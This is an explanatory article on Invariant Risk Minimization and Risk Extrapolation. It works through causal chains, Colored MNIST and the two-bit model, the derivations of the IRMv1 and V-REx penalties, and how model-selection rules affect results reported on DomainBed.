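# Do Invariant Risk Minimization and Risk Extrapolation Learn Causal Features?

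## Spurious correlations, environments and causes

Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM, 2019) and Risk Extrapolation (REx, 2020) are two methods for training machine-learning models on data from several sources. Both penalize a model when what it has learned does not hold equally well in all of the sources. They are meant to keep the model from relying on spurious correlations, which are patterns that help it predict on its training data but fail elsewhere. A standard example is a classifier that distinguishes cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a model can classify nearly every training picture correctly by the color of the ground, but it then labels a cow on a beach as a camel.

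*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) presents this story as a thought experiment. The cow example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which tested a commercial image tagger on three real photographs of cows. The tagger labelled a cow in a pasture "cow" with confidence 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included water, beach and seashore, but no animal. It labelled the third photograph "mammal" but not "cow".

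Three pictures are weak evidence, but that paper also reports error rates on images from wildlife cameras at 20 fixed locations in the American Southwest. A classifier trained on images from ten of the locations misclassified 19.06% of new images from those ten and 41.04% of images from nine others. When Beery and colleagues cropped each picture to the animal, the error rates fell to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the rate at the unseen locations was still more than double the rate at the familiar ones. So the scenery around the animal is probably not the whole explanation, since lighting and camera type also differ between locations.

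Newer systems also rely on spurious correlations, though it is hard to measure how much. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examined image questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly and identified 124 misleading cues, such as an umbrella that leads a model to call a sunny scene rainy. All 15 vision-language models tested scored below the 40.7% expected from random guessing on the 124 original questions, but between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same benchmarks. That gap overstates the everyday problem because the 124 questions were drawn from a strong model's errors. Better evidence comes from a check with synthetic images, in which the researchers kept a question only if removing the cue raised the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points.

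Those models date from 2025 or earlier, but *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) still treats background shortcuts as an open problem. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) cautions that a drop in accuracy on unusual backgrounds does not by itself show that a model relies on the background, because confusion between similar classes can also cause the drop.

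### Risk and environments

An environment is one source or condition of data collection, such as a country, a hospital or a camera location. Each environment $e$ has its own distribution of inputs $X$ and labels $Y$. The risk of a predictor $f$ in that environment is its expected loss there:

$$R_e(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)\right]$$

where the loss $\ell$ measures how bad a single prediction is. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) is ordinary training: pool the data from all training environments and minimize the average loss. By that standard a cow detector that relies on pasture has done nothing wrong. Pasture really does lower the average loss on the training pictures.

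Out-of-distribution generalization also requires low risk in environments that supplied no training data. Arjovsky and colleagues write the goal as minimizing the worst-case risk, $\max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{all}} R_e(f)$, so its difficulty depends on which environments belong to $\mathcal{E}_{all}$. If all conceivable ones do, the task is hopeless. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024), a set of lecture notes, shows this with a two-label problem in which the inputs stay the same but the label probabilities are swapped, so that whatever made one label likely now makes the other likely. Anything a model learns from the original data makes it worse on the swapped data, so the only way to avoid this is to learn nothing.

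Any method therefore has to assume something about how environments differ. IRM and REx use differences among the training environments to identify unreliable features. Suppose pasture appears behind 80% of the cows photographed in one country and 90% in another. Both figures are high, so ERM trained on the pooled pictures will use pasture. The difference between the figures suggests that pasture may be unreliable, but pooling the pictures removes that information.

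Environments can differ in two ways that call for different remedies. The joint distribution factors as $P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X)$. Under covariate shift, only $P(X)$ changes, so the mix of inputs is different but the distribution of labels for a given input stays the same. $P(Y \mid X)$ can also change, as in the same lecture notes' example of a COVID-19 diagnosis model built in the winter of 2021 and used in the winter of 2024. By then the disease is much rarer, so the same cough is weaker evidence of it, and the model diagnoses too many cases.

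The cow example is the most famous illustration of the problem but not a clean case of it, because the kind of shift depends on what one counts as the input. The probability of "cow" given only the color of the ground changes from country to country, but given the whole photograph it hardly changes, because a person can see the animal. Arjovsky and colleagues concede, in a closing dialogue between two fictional students, that where human annotators label pictures almost deterministically, $P(Y \mid X)$ is often stable and ERM "has great chances of succeeding". *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), which introduced REx, concludes that one should not expect IRM to improve on ERM under pure covariate shift.

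### Causes and interventions

To say what a cause is, both papers use structural causal models. Such a model is a list of equations, one per variable, each stating how the variable arises from its direct causes and some independent noise:

$$X_i \leftarrow f_i(\text{direct causes of } X_i,\ N_i)$$

The arrow means assignment, as in a computer program. No variable may cause itself, directly or indirectly. An intervention replaces one or more of the equations, for example by fixing a variable at a chosen value.

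Intervening on a variable differs from observing it, as Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) illustrate in *Causal Machine Learning* with a farmer's lawn sprinkler. Observing that the sprinkler ran for ten minutes gives evidence about the season, and so about rain, but setting it to run for ten minutes gives evidence about neither. They also show that a diagram with some arrows reversed, in which slippery pavement comes before rain, can imply the same statistical independences as the sensible diagram, so the same observations may fit both.

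Arjovsky and colleagues build their main example from a chain of three variables, a cause $X_1$, the label $Y$ and an effect $X_2$:

$$X_1 \leftarrow N_1, \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + N_Y, \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + N_2$$

The three noise terms are independent and Gaussian with mean zero. $N_1$ and $N_Y$ both have variance $\sigma^2$, which depends on the environment, and $N_2$ has variance 1. The feature $X_1$ is causal, meaning it directly causes the label in the process that generated the data, and $X_2$ is anticausal, meaning it is an effect of the label. We fit a least-squares regression for $Y$ in each of two training environments, one with $\sigma^2 = 10$ and one with $\sigma^2 = 20$.

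| Inputs to the regression | Weights at $\sigma^2 = 10$ | Weights at $\sigma^2 = 20$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ only | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| both | 0.09 on $X_1$, 0.91 on $X_2$ | 0.05 on $X_1$, 0.95 on $X_2$ |

Only the regression on $X_1$ has the same coefficient in both environments. ERM still relies mostly on $X_2$, because $X_2$ differs from the label by noise of variance 1, while $X_1$ differs from it by noise of variance 10 or 20. With equal amounts of data from both environments, ERM puts a weight of about 0.94 on $X_2$. If we set $X_2$ to one million by intervention, the label does not change, since $X_2$ does not appear in its equation, but the ERM prediction is off by roughly 940,000. The regression on $X_1$ remains as accurate as before.

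The example works because Arjovsky and colleagues allow only interventions that leave the expected label, given its direct causes, unchanged and keep its variance bounded. If interventions could change the equation for $Y$ arbitrarily, the relation between $X_1$ and $Y$ would change as well, and causes would predict $Y$ no more reliably than effects.

### Stable or causal?

A feature may have the same relation to the label in every environment, and it may be a cause of the label. These are different properties, but they are easy to confuse in the chain because each feature there has either both or neither.

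A correlation can be stable without being causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and moonlight. The phase of the moon drives both the tidal range and the brightness of the night. Neither causes the other, so altering the tide would not brighten the sky. The relation between them is stable enough to use for forecasts year after year, but it is useless for changing the tide.

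The word "spurious" obscures the difference between causal and stable features because it has two meanings. In statistics it means non-causal, so the link between tides and moonlight is spurious. Machine-learning researchers mostly use it differently. Of 287 papers that Bell and Wang examined, 12 relied on a causal definition, while 126 described a spurious correlation as one that fails to generalize. Some texts merge the two meanings. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* proposes calling any correlation causal if it holds at both training and test time, which makes every stable correlation causal by definition. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* is more careful, noting that invariant prediction can sometimes exploit non-causal relationships and that choosing interventions requires a truly causal model. The meaning based on stability is the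 one that fits IRM and REx. In this sense, a feature is spurious if its relation to the label changes between environments, whatever its causal role.

With images, it can be unclear whether the pixels cause the label or the label causes the pixels. Arjovsky and colleagues report Bernhard Schölkopf's view that recognizing handwritten digits is an anticausal problem, because the writer had a digit in mind first and the pixels are its effect. Their own position is that the pixels are the cause, because a person looked at them to produce the label. Each view is right for one meaning of "the label", which can be either the digit the writer intended or the one an annotator recorded. When the input is an X-ray and the label is a biopsy result, the label doesn't come from anyone looking at the image.

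### Colored MNIST

A synthetic dataset avoids that dispute, because its makers decide what causes what. Arjovsky and colleagues made theirs, Colored MNIST, from MNIST, a standard collection of grayscale handwritten digits. The recipe has three steps:

1. Give each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0–4 and 1 for the digits 5–9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label, which the model has to predict.
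3. Choose a color that matches the final label, red for 1 and green for 0, then switch to the other color with probability 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.

The REx paper reverses the pairing of colors and classes, which makes no difference. The share of images in which each feature agrees with the final label is as follows.

| Feature | Training 1 | Training 2 | Test |
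|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Color | 80% | 90% | 10% |

A model that uses only shape can reach at most 75% accuracy in any environment. A model that uses only color reaches 85% accuracy on the two training environments combined, but 10% at test.

Because of the random flip in step 2, color carries information about the label that shape lacks. Without the flip, shape would determine the label completely, color would add nothing, and $P(Y \mid X)$ would be the same in every environment, much as with photographs of cows. With the flip, the relation between the label and the entire input changes across environments, which is the kind of shift IRM targets. An image of a red 7 has label 1 with probability 92% in the first training environment, 96% in the second and 25% at test.

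The dataset is built so that shape causes the label and the label causes the color, the same chain as before. Changing the color of a finished image therefore doesn't change its label. Shape is both stable and causal in this dataset, and color is neither, so a method that learns to ignore color might do so because color is unstable or because it doesn't cause the label.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces the dataset to two bits. The label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The shape bit $X_1$ is a copy of $Y$ whose sign is flipped with probability $\alpha$, and the color bit $X_2$ is another copy, flipped independently with probability $\beta$. Each environment is a pair $(\alpha, \beta)$. The training environments are (0.25, 0.2) and (0.25, 0.1), and the test environment is (0.25, 0.9). This reduction leaves out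 the difficulty of recognizing shapes from pixels, whereas a neural network can detect color with almost no effort. But it makes it possible to calculate exactly which predictor minimizes each training objective, assuming unlimited data.

ERM with squared loss outputs 0.89 when both bits are $+1$, and $-0.31$ when shape is $+1$ and color is $-1$. The output always has the same sign as the color bit. In the test environment this predictor is wrong 90% of the time and has a loss of 0.985, which is worse than the loss of 0.5 from always outputting zero. The best predictor from shape alone has a loss of 0.375 in all three environments. Collecting more data from the same two training environments would not fix ERM's failure, because these results are already calculated for infinite data.

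In the two-bit model the arrows run from $Y$ to both bits, so shape is an effect of the label, whereas in Colored MNIST it is a cause. The joint probabilities are still the same in every environment. Choosing the label by a fair coin toss and copying it to the shape with a 25% error rate gives the same distribution as choosing the shape by coin toss and copying it to the label with that error rate. A learner that has only these data can discover that the relation between shape and label is stable, but not which one causes the other. Finding that out would require intervening on the shape to see whether the label changes.

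## How IRM and REx train a model

IRM and REx both keep the ERM objective and add a condition that compares the training environments. IRM requires a single final classifier that is optimal in every environment, while REx requires similar risks in every environment. These conditions can favor different features even on the same data.

### The IRM objective

IRM splits a predictor into two parts. A representation $\Phi$ turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$ turns the features into a prediction, so the whole predictor is $w \circ \Phi$. (Arjovsky and colleagues say "classifier" even when the task is regression.) The ideal objective is

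$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} R_e(w \circ \Phi)$$

under the constraint that no other classifier $u$ has a lower risk on the same features in any training environment:

$$R_e(w \circ \Phi) \le R_e(u \circ \Phi) \quad \text{for all } u \text{ and all } e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}$$

where $\mathcal{E}_{tr}$ is the set of training environments. The sum is the ERM part. To check the constraint, hold the representation fixed and train a new classifier on each environment separately: $w$ has to do as well as each of them. A representation that keeps only the color of the ground fails this test, because green ground is stronger evidence of a cow in one country than in another.

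Some useless representations satisfy the constraint. If the average label is the same in every environment, a representation that maps every input to zero satisfies it, because the same constant prediction is then best in all of them. The objective includes the ERM term to rule out this kind of representation.

This objective is hard to optimize because it has two levels. Checking the constraint for a candidate $\Phi$ requires one inner optimization per environment, and training a neural network produces a new candidate at every step. IRMv1 is the result of a series of simplifications to this objective.

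### From the constraint to a gradient penalty

The first simplification replaces the constraint with a penalty, so that the model minimizes

$$\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} R_e(w \circ \Phi) + \lambda\, \mathbb{D}(w, \Phi, e)$$

where $\mathbb{D}$ measures how far $w$ is from optimal in environment $e$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The squared distance between $w$ and the environment's own best classifier is a poor choice for $\mathbb{D}$, though an obvious one, and the three-variable chain shows why. In that chain, $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$. The noise variance $\sigma^2$ is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, and only the regression on $X_1$ alone is the same in both. Suppose the representation outputs $X_1$ and $cX_2$, and $w$ gives them weights 1 and 0. The representation we want has $c = 0$.

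For any nonzero $c$, however small, least squares can undo the shrinking by giving the second feature a weight proportional to $1/c$. At $\sigma^2 = 10$ the squared distance is $0.83\,(1 + 1/c^2)$, which is 83 at $c = 0.1$, 1.7 at $c = 1$ and 0.83 at $c = 10$. At $c = 0$ it drops to zero. So the penalty grows without bound as $c$ approaches 0, the right answer, and gradient descent would push $c$ away from it. (Arjovsky and colleagues write that this penalty approaches zero for large $c$. By the formula it levels off at 0.83, but it still decreases as $c$ grows.) They also tried regularizing the regressions heavily, which didn't fix the problem.

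Their replacement avoids computing the best classifier at all. In least squares, $w$ is optimal exactly when it satisfies the normal equations, so the penalty can measure how badly $w$ violates them:

$$\mathbb{D}_{lin}(w, \Phi, e) = \left\| \mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top\right] w - \mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(X^e)Y^e\right] \right\|^2$$

In the same example this equals $c^2\sigma^4$, or $100c^2$ at $\sigma^2 = 10$, which is a parabola with its lowest point at $c = 0$.

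Rescaling can drive the new penalty toward zero without making the predictor any more stable. Halving every feature and doubling the classifier's weights leaves the predictions unchanged but cuts $\mathbb{D}_{lin}$ to a quarter of its value, and the step can be repeated indefinitely. Arjovsky and colleagues prevent this by fixing $w$ in advance and training only $\Phi$. Fixing $w$ barely restricts the model, because $\Phi$ can absorb any invertible transformation that $w$ would have applied.

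If $w$ can be any fixed nonzero vector, it can be $(1, 0, \dots, 0)$, and then only the first feature affects the prediction. So we may as well let $\Phi$ output a single number, the prediction itself, and let $w$ be the number 1. This looks like a trick, since the classifier no longer does anything. For linear models with convex, differentiable risks, Arjovsky and colleagues justify it with a theorem. Write the whole predictor as a vector of weights $v$. Then $v$ splits into some representation and a classifier that is optimal in every environment if and only if

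$$v^\top \nabla R_e(v) = 0 \quad \text{for every } e$$

In words, no environment's risk would fall if we scaled all the weights up or down together.

On the chain, this condition is enough to find the causal regression. For a predictor $aX_1 + bX_2$ it becomes

$$\sigma^2\left(a^2 + 2ab + 2b^2 - a - 2b\right) + b^2 = 0$$

This holds at both $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$ only if the bracket and $b^2$ are both zero, so $b = 0$ and $a$ is 0 or 1. Setting $a = 0$ predicts zero everywhere, with risks of 20 and 40. Setting $a = 1$ gives the regression on $X_1$, which has risks of 10 and 20 and therefore minimizes the ERM part of the objective between the two. With more features, each environment's condition describes an ellipsoid in the space of weights. These ellipsoids can intersect in several disconnected pieces, one of which contains the zero predictor, so the result of training may depend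 on the initial weights.

The last step extends the penalty beyond least squares. For squared error, the violation of the normal equations is, up to a constant factor, the gradient of the risk with respect to $w$. A gradient exists for other losses too, including the cross-entropy loss common in classification. That gives IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} R_e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1.0}\, R_e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2$$

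If the model has several outputs, the same scalar multiplies all of them.

This penalty is the square of a gradient, and a small batch of data gives only a noisy estimate of that gradient. Squaring a noisy estimate gives a value that is too large on average, so Arjovsky and colleagues instead multiply the gradients from two separate batches, which makes the penalty estimate unbiased. Their sample code for a version of the chain weights the error term at 0.00001 against the penalty, equivalent to $\lambda = 100{,}000$.

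The scalar classifier is convenient, but it weakens the test. A predictor can pass when only rescaling is allowed and still fail against a more flexible classifier. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open how much it matters. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) avoids the restriction by giving each environment its own classifier and predicting with their average. Training updates the classifiers in turn, each to lower the risk in its own environment. It stops at a Nash equilibrium, where changing any one classifier alone cannot lower the risk in its environment. If sums and multiples of allowed classifiers are also allowed, changing one classifier can turn the average into any allowed classifier. The average at equilibrium must therefore be optimal in every environment, which is the original IRM constraint. The argument covers nonlinear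 classifiers, including ReLU neural networks of any depth.

The simpler version, IRMv1 with the classifier fixed at 1, is still the usual one. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies IRM to text classification, describes it as the typical way to train with IRM.

### IRMv1 on two bits

The two-bit version of Colored MNIST is small enough to work through by hand. Take a predictor that multiplies one bit by a number $a$, and use half the squared error as the loss, as Kamath and colleagues do. Let $c_e$ be the bit's correlation with the label in environment $e$. Both the bit and the label are $\pm 1$, so their squares are always 1, and

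$$R_e(w \cdot aX) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(w^2a^2 - 2wa\,c_e + 1\right), \qquad \nabla_{w \mid w=1} R_e = a(a - c_e)$$

The gradient is zero only if $a = 0$ or $a = c_e$. Shape disagrees with the label 25% of the time in both training environments, so its correlation with the label is 0.5 in both, and $a = 0.5$ removes the penalty. Color disagrees with the label 20% of the time in one environment and 10% in the other, so its correlations are 0.6 and 0.8, and no nonzero $a$ removes the penalty in both.

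| Predictor | Gradients | Sum of squared gradients | Sum of risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 × shape | 0, 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 × color | 0.07, −0.07 | 0.0098 | 0.51 |
| always 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |

The color predictor in the table is the one ERM would choose if given only color. Its gradients have opposite signs because its predictions are too confident in the first environment and not confident enough in the second, so no single rescaling is optimal in both. But its total risk is well below that of shape, and its penalty is tiny. Among predictors that use one bit, shape has the lower penalized risk only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 25. Kamath and colleagues confirm that the ideal IRM objective also selects 0.5 × shape on these environments when predictors can use both bits.

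### Risk Extrapolation

REx grew out of robust optimization, which minimizes the worst risk over a set of possible environments. Its closest relative is group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which minimizes $\max_e R_e(f)$, the highest risk among the training environments. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) apply group DRO to predefined groups within a training set. They found that it does little by itself for a large neural network, because a network that fits all its training data has almost no loss in any group. Combined with strong regularization or early stopping, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks.

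Group DRO also protects against every mixture of the training environments. The risk on a mixture is a weighted average of the individual risks, so it can't exceed the largest of them. Group DRO doesn't offer this protection outside those mixtures. In the two-bit model, every mixture has a color error rate between 0.1 and 0.2, while the test environment has a rate of 0.9.

Group DRO also has trouble when one environment is noisier than the rest. *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (2025) constructs a case in which minimizing the largest squared error recovers the regression for the noisiest training environment. On the chain, group DRO likewise selects the regression for $\sigma^2 = 20$, which puts a weight of 0.95 on the effect $X_2$.

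MM-REx extends group DRO by letting some of the mixing weights be negative. With $m$ training environments, it minimizes

$$\max_{\substack{\sum_e \lambda_e = 1 \\ \lambda_e \ge \lambda_{min}}} \sum_{e=1}^m \lambda_e R_e(f) = (1 - m\lambda_{min}) \max_e R_e(f) + \lambda_{min} \sum_{e=1}^m R_e(f)$$

Setting $\lambda_{min} = 0$ recovers group DRO. A negative $\lambda_{min}$ extrapolates by exaggerating differences between the training environments.

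On the two bits, extrapolation reaches the test environment if the first training environment has a weight of 8 and the second a weight of −7. The color error rate is then $8 \times 0.2 - 7 \times 0.1 = 0.9$, and the full distribution of bits and labels also matches the test environment. Swapping the weights gives a color error rate of −0.6, which no real environment could have. MM-REx includes such impossible environments in its worst case, and *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* leaves their effect on optimization as an open question.

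V-REx drops the worst case and penalizes the variance of the risks:

$$\min_f \ \sum_{e=1}^m R_e(f) + \gamma\, \mathrm{Var}\left(\{R_1(f), \dots, R_m(f)\}\right)$$

Here $\gamma = 0$ gives ERM (for environments with equal amounts of data), and a very large $\gamma$ forces the risks to be equal. With two environments, MM-REx in effect penalizes the absolute difference between the risks, and V-REx penalizes the squared difference. The REx paper found V-REx simpler, more stable and more effective than MM-REx, possibly because its gradients change more smoothly as the risks approach each other.

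We can see how these objectives rank features by comparing two fixed rules, one that always predicts from color and one that always predicts from shape. The arithmetic below is illustrative, not an experimental result, and uses error rates as the risks.

| Objective | Color rule (errors 0.2 and 0.1) | Shape rule (errors 0.25 and 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, average error | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Group DRO, worst error | 0.2 | 0.25 |
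| MM-REx with $\lambda_{min} = -1$ | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| V-REx with $\gamma = 100$ | 0.55 | 0.5 |

ERM and group DRO prefer color, and both forms of REx prefer shape. MM-REx switches to shape once $\lambda_{min}$ falls below −0.5. For V-REx, the color rule has a total error of 0.3 and a variance of 0.0025, and the shape rule has a total error of 0.5 and a variance of 0. Shape wins when $0.3 + 0.0025\gamma > 0.5$, so $\gamma$ has to exceed 80. (This takes the variance as the average squared deviation. Dividing by $m - 1$ instead would halve the threshold to 40.)

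A strong REx penalty can train a model to do worse in some environments. In V-REx, the gradient of each environment's risk has an effective weight of $1 + \frac{2\gamma}{m}(R_e - \bar R)$, where $\bar R$ is the average risk. With the color rule's risks and $\gamma = 80$, the weights are 5 and −3. A training step then pushes the risk down in the first environment and up in the second, where color works best. This is how the method discourages reliance on a feature that helps more in one environment than in another.

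The IRMv1 and V-REx penalties can both be zero or close to it even when a model hasn't learned invariant features. A model that always outputs zero has an IRMv1 penalty of zero, and if the labels are balanced, its risk is the same in every environment, so its V-REx penalty is zero too. A network that has memorized its training images has almost no loss in any environment, so both penalties are close to zero. The REx paper therefore suggests raising the penalty weight after the network has learned some predictive features but before it starts to memorize.

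The form of a penalty affects what happens as its weight grows. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (Wang, He and Cui, 2026) analyzes this in small models. A term that grows with the square of a shortcut's strength can remove the shortcut completely at a finite weight, whereas a term that grows with the fourth power only shrinks it gradually and leaves some of it. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) combines IRM and REx by extrapolating the IRMv1 penalty across environments the way REx extrapolates risk. It also proposes a term for the penalty's variance.

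### Three kinds of stability

"Stable across environments" can mean at least three things:

- Equal risk: the predictor has the same expected loss in every environment. REx enforces this on the training environments.
- A shared optimal predictor: one classifier on top of the representation is best everywhere. This is the IRM constraint. For squared error and cross-entropy, it means that the average label given the features, $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \Phi(X)]$, is the same in all environments wherever their features overlap. IRMv1 enforces only the weaker scalar version.
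- An equal conditional distribution: the whole of $P(Y \mid \Phi(X))$ is the same, including the spread of labels around the average. Invariant causal prediction, an older method for selecting causes from a list of variables, comes closest to enforcing this. It looks for a set of variables whose prediction errors have the same distribution in every environment.

If the conditional distribution is the same across environments, then the environments share an optimal predictor. But sharing an optimal predictor and having equal risk don't imply each other, and all three conditions differ in the chain.

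| | $1 \times X_1$ (the cause) | $1 \times X_2$ (the effect) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk at $\sigma^2 = 10$ and 20 | 10 and 20 | 1 and 1 |
| Best weight on the feature | 1 and 1 | 0.95 and 0.98 |
| Variance of $Y$ given the feature | 10 and 20 | 0.95 and 0.98 |

IRM chooses the cause here because it has a shared optimal predictor, though it has neither of the other two kinds of stability. REx chooses the effect, which has only equal risk, and only when used with a weight of 1. The risk of $aX_1 + bX_2$ is $\sigma^2\left[(1-a-b)^2 + (1-b)^2\right] + b^2$, which stays the same as $\sigma^2$ changes only if $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. With a strong enough penalty, REx therefore predicts the label from its effect.

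Whether that is a mistake depends on the new environments. If they differ from the training environments only in $\sigma^2$, the effect is the much better feature, because its risk is 1 however noisy the label becomes. But an intervention on $X_2$ can make the prediction badly wrong. The training data contain no sign of such an intervention, since the equation for $X_2$ was the same in both environments.

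The REx paper analyzes a general version of the chain and shows that what REx learns depends on which noise term varies. REx recovers the causal regression if only the noise in the effect changes, because equal risk then requires a weight of zero on the effect. If only the noise in the label changes, it recovers the anticausal regression. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) adds the case where only the noise in the cause changes. With the chain's coefficients of 1, any two weights that sum to 1 then give equal risk, and the best pair generally uses both cause and effect. This case is pure covariate shift, so ERM would learn the same weights.

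The REx paper tried to adjust for noisy environments by subtracting the variance of the label from each environment's risk. This failed, and it also hurt performance in cases that plain REx had handled well. The chain suggests why the adjustment failed. The variance of the label is 20 in one environment and 40 in the other, so the adjusted risks of the causal regression are still unequal, at −10 and −20.

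*Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) states that methods looking for the causal predictor through equal risks have to assume that the label is equally noisy in every environment. Matching prediction functions instead requires only that the average label, given its causes, stay the same.

In exchange, REx responds to covariate shift, which the IRM constraint does not. The REx paper illustrates this with an input that takes the values 0, 1 or 2. The training environments differ in how the label depends on the input when it is 2, and in how often 0 appears relative to 1. Both methods would produce a model that does not predict the label at 2. If the model's capacity were limited, IRM would divide it between 0 and 1 according to how common they were in training, whereas REx would favor an equal split, in case the rarer value becomes common later.

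Colored MNIST does not distinguish between the three kinds of stability, because shape has the same error rate, the same best weight and the same conditional distribution of labels in every environment. Methods that enforce different kinds of stability can therefore all succeed on it.

The two papers also differ in what they claim about causes. Arjovsky and colleagues present IRM as a way to estimate "nonlinear, invariant, causal predictors", and they treat invariance as the main feature of causation. One of their examples is the ideal gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature under many experimental conditions, although it is hard to say which of them causes which. On that broad view, finding a stable relation is a large part of finding a causal one. This standard is looser than one that defines a causal feature as a direct cause of the label, so a method could meet it without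 finding the label's direct causes.

The REx paper aims for generalization and holds that equal risks can also achieve causal discovery under certain conditions. Its theorems assume that the inputs include all the direct causes of the label, that environments differ only through interventions on the inputs, and that the label is equally predictable at every input value. The chain violates the second assumption, because $\sigma^2$ also sets the noise in the label.

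## What the colored-digit experiments show

Colored MNIST is the only image task in the paper that introduced IRM. The REx paper and many later papers also use it. Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in both training and test, while color agrees with the label 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments but only 10% of the time at test.

Arjovsky and colleagues trained small networks with two hidden layers on this task, ten times for each method. They shrank each digit to 14 by 14 pixels. According to Kamath and colleagues, training took 501 steps, each on the whole training set. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* kept the settings of the IRM experiment and replaced only the penalty.

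| Method | Accuracy in training environments (%) | Accuracy at test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
| Group DRO | 88.9 ± 0.3 | 22.3 ± 4.6 |
| IRM | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
| V-REx | 71.5 ± 1.0 | 68.7 ± 0.9 |
| MM-REx | 72.4 ± 1.8 | 66.1 ± 1.5 |
| ERM on gray images | 73.5 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.4 |
| Best possible from shape | 75 | 75 |

IRM closes about nine tenths of the accuracy gap between ERM and the network that sees only gray images. Group DRO ends up near ERM, as expected of a method that protects only against mixtures of the training environments. The table doesn't show which of IRM, V-REx and MM-REx is best, because IRM's accuracy has a standard deviation of 2.5 points between runs, which is more than the gap between IRM and either version of REx.

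ERM reaches 87.4% training accuracy, although no rule based on color and shape can exceed 85% on the two training environments combined. The extra accuracy must come from memorizing individual images, which causes problems for both penalties.

According to the caption to the REx results, the struck-through figures came from tuning on the test set, which is a serious qualification on this task.

### Model selection

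Users of these methods train many networks with different penalty weights and stopping times, then usually keep the one with the highest accuracy on validation images from the training environments. On Colored MNIST, this rule favors networks that rely on color, which IRM and REx are meant to avoid. A network that relies on color scores about 85% on these images, while one that relies on shape scores at most 75%. IRM's networks score about 71%, so the rule would rank them below any network that relies on color, even though their test accuracy is about 50 points higher than ERM's.

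*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), which introduced the DomainBed benchmark suite, compares methods under a fixed selection rule. DomainBed uses each of the three Colored MNIST environments in turn as the test environment and trains on the other two. The columns below give the share of test images on which color agrees with the label. The averages for the second selection rule are simple arithmetic means.

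| Method and source of validation data | 90% | 80% | 10% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, training environments | 72.7 | 73.2 | 10.0 | 52.0 |
| IRM, training environments | 72.0 | 73.2 | 10.1 | 51.8 |
| ERM, one held-out training environment | 46.0 | 46.6 | 10.0 | 34.2 |
| IRM, one held-out training environment | 49.3 | 49.5 | 10.0 | 36.3 |

The REx paper adds V-REx under the first rule, with an average of 52.1%. So by this measure ERM, IRM and V-REx are indistinguishable.

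The averages near 52% are misleading, though, because they don't reflect the result of any of the three tests. Only the third column repeats the original experiment, and there IRM scores 10.1%, which is what a network gets by using only color. The other two columns are easy. For example, when the 90% environment is the test, the training data combine environments where color agrees with the label 80% and 10% of the time. Color is then right on 45% of the pooled images, so it is nearly useless and ordinary training learns shape. IRM has nothing to add in those two columns, and the selection rule removed its advantage in the third, where it could have helped.

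The second rule trains on some of the training environments, validates on the one left out, and keeps the settings that do best there. It does worse than the first rule, though it sounds better suited to the problem. In the third column, using color still improves accuracy in both held-out environments. In the first two, a network trained on a single environment learns that environment's color pattern and fails on the held-out one, where the pattern is reversed. The settings that do best are probably those with which the network barely learns anything, which would explain final accuracies just under 50%.

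DomainBed also allows a third rule, which selects models using labeled data from the test environment. *Cross Contrasting Feature Perturbation for Domain Generalization* (2023) describes the split as 20% of the test environment's images for validation and 80% for the final test. This rule favors shape, but it requires labels from the environment that is supposed to be unknown. The REx paper calls such access inappropriate for this kind of problem.

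In *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022) openly used test accuracy to choose penalty weights and stopping times on the original version of the task. (Lopez-Paz and Bottou also co-wrote the IRM paper.) After some initial training with ERM, IRMv1 reached 68.9% and V-REx 69.3%, while ERM reached only 27.3% under the same conditions. Using the test data for selection therefore helps ERM a little, but it doesn't explain the advantage of the other two methods. The penalties produced some candidate networks that mostly use shape.

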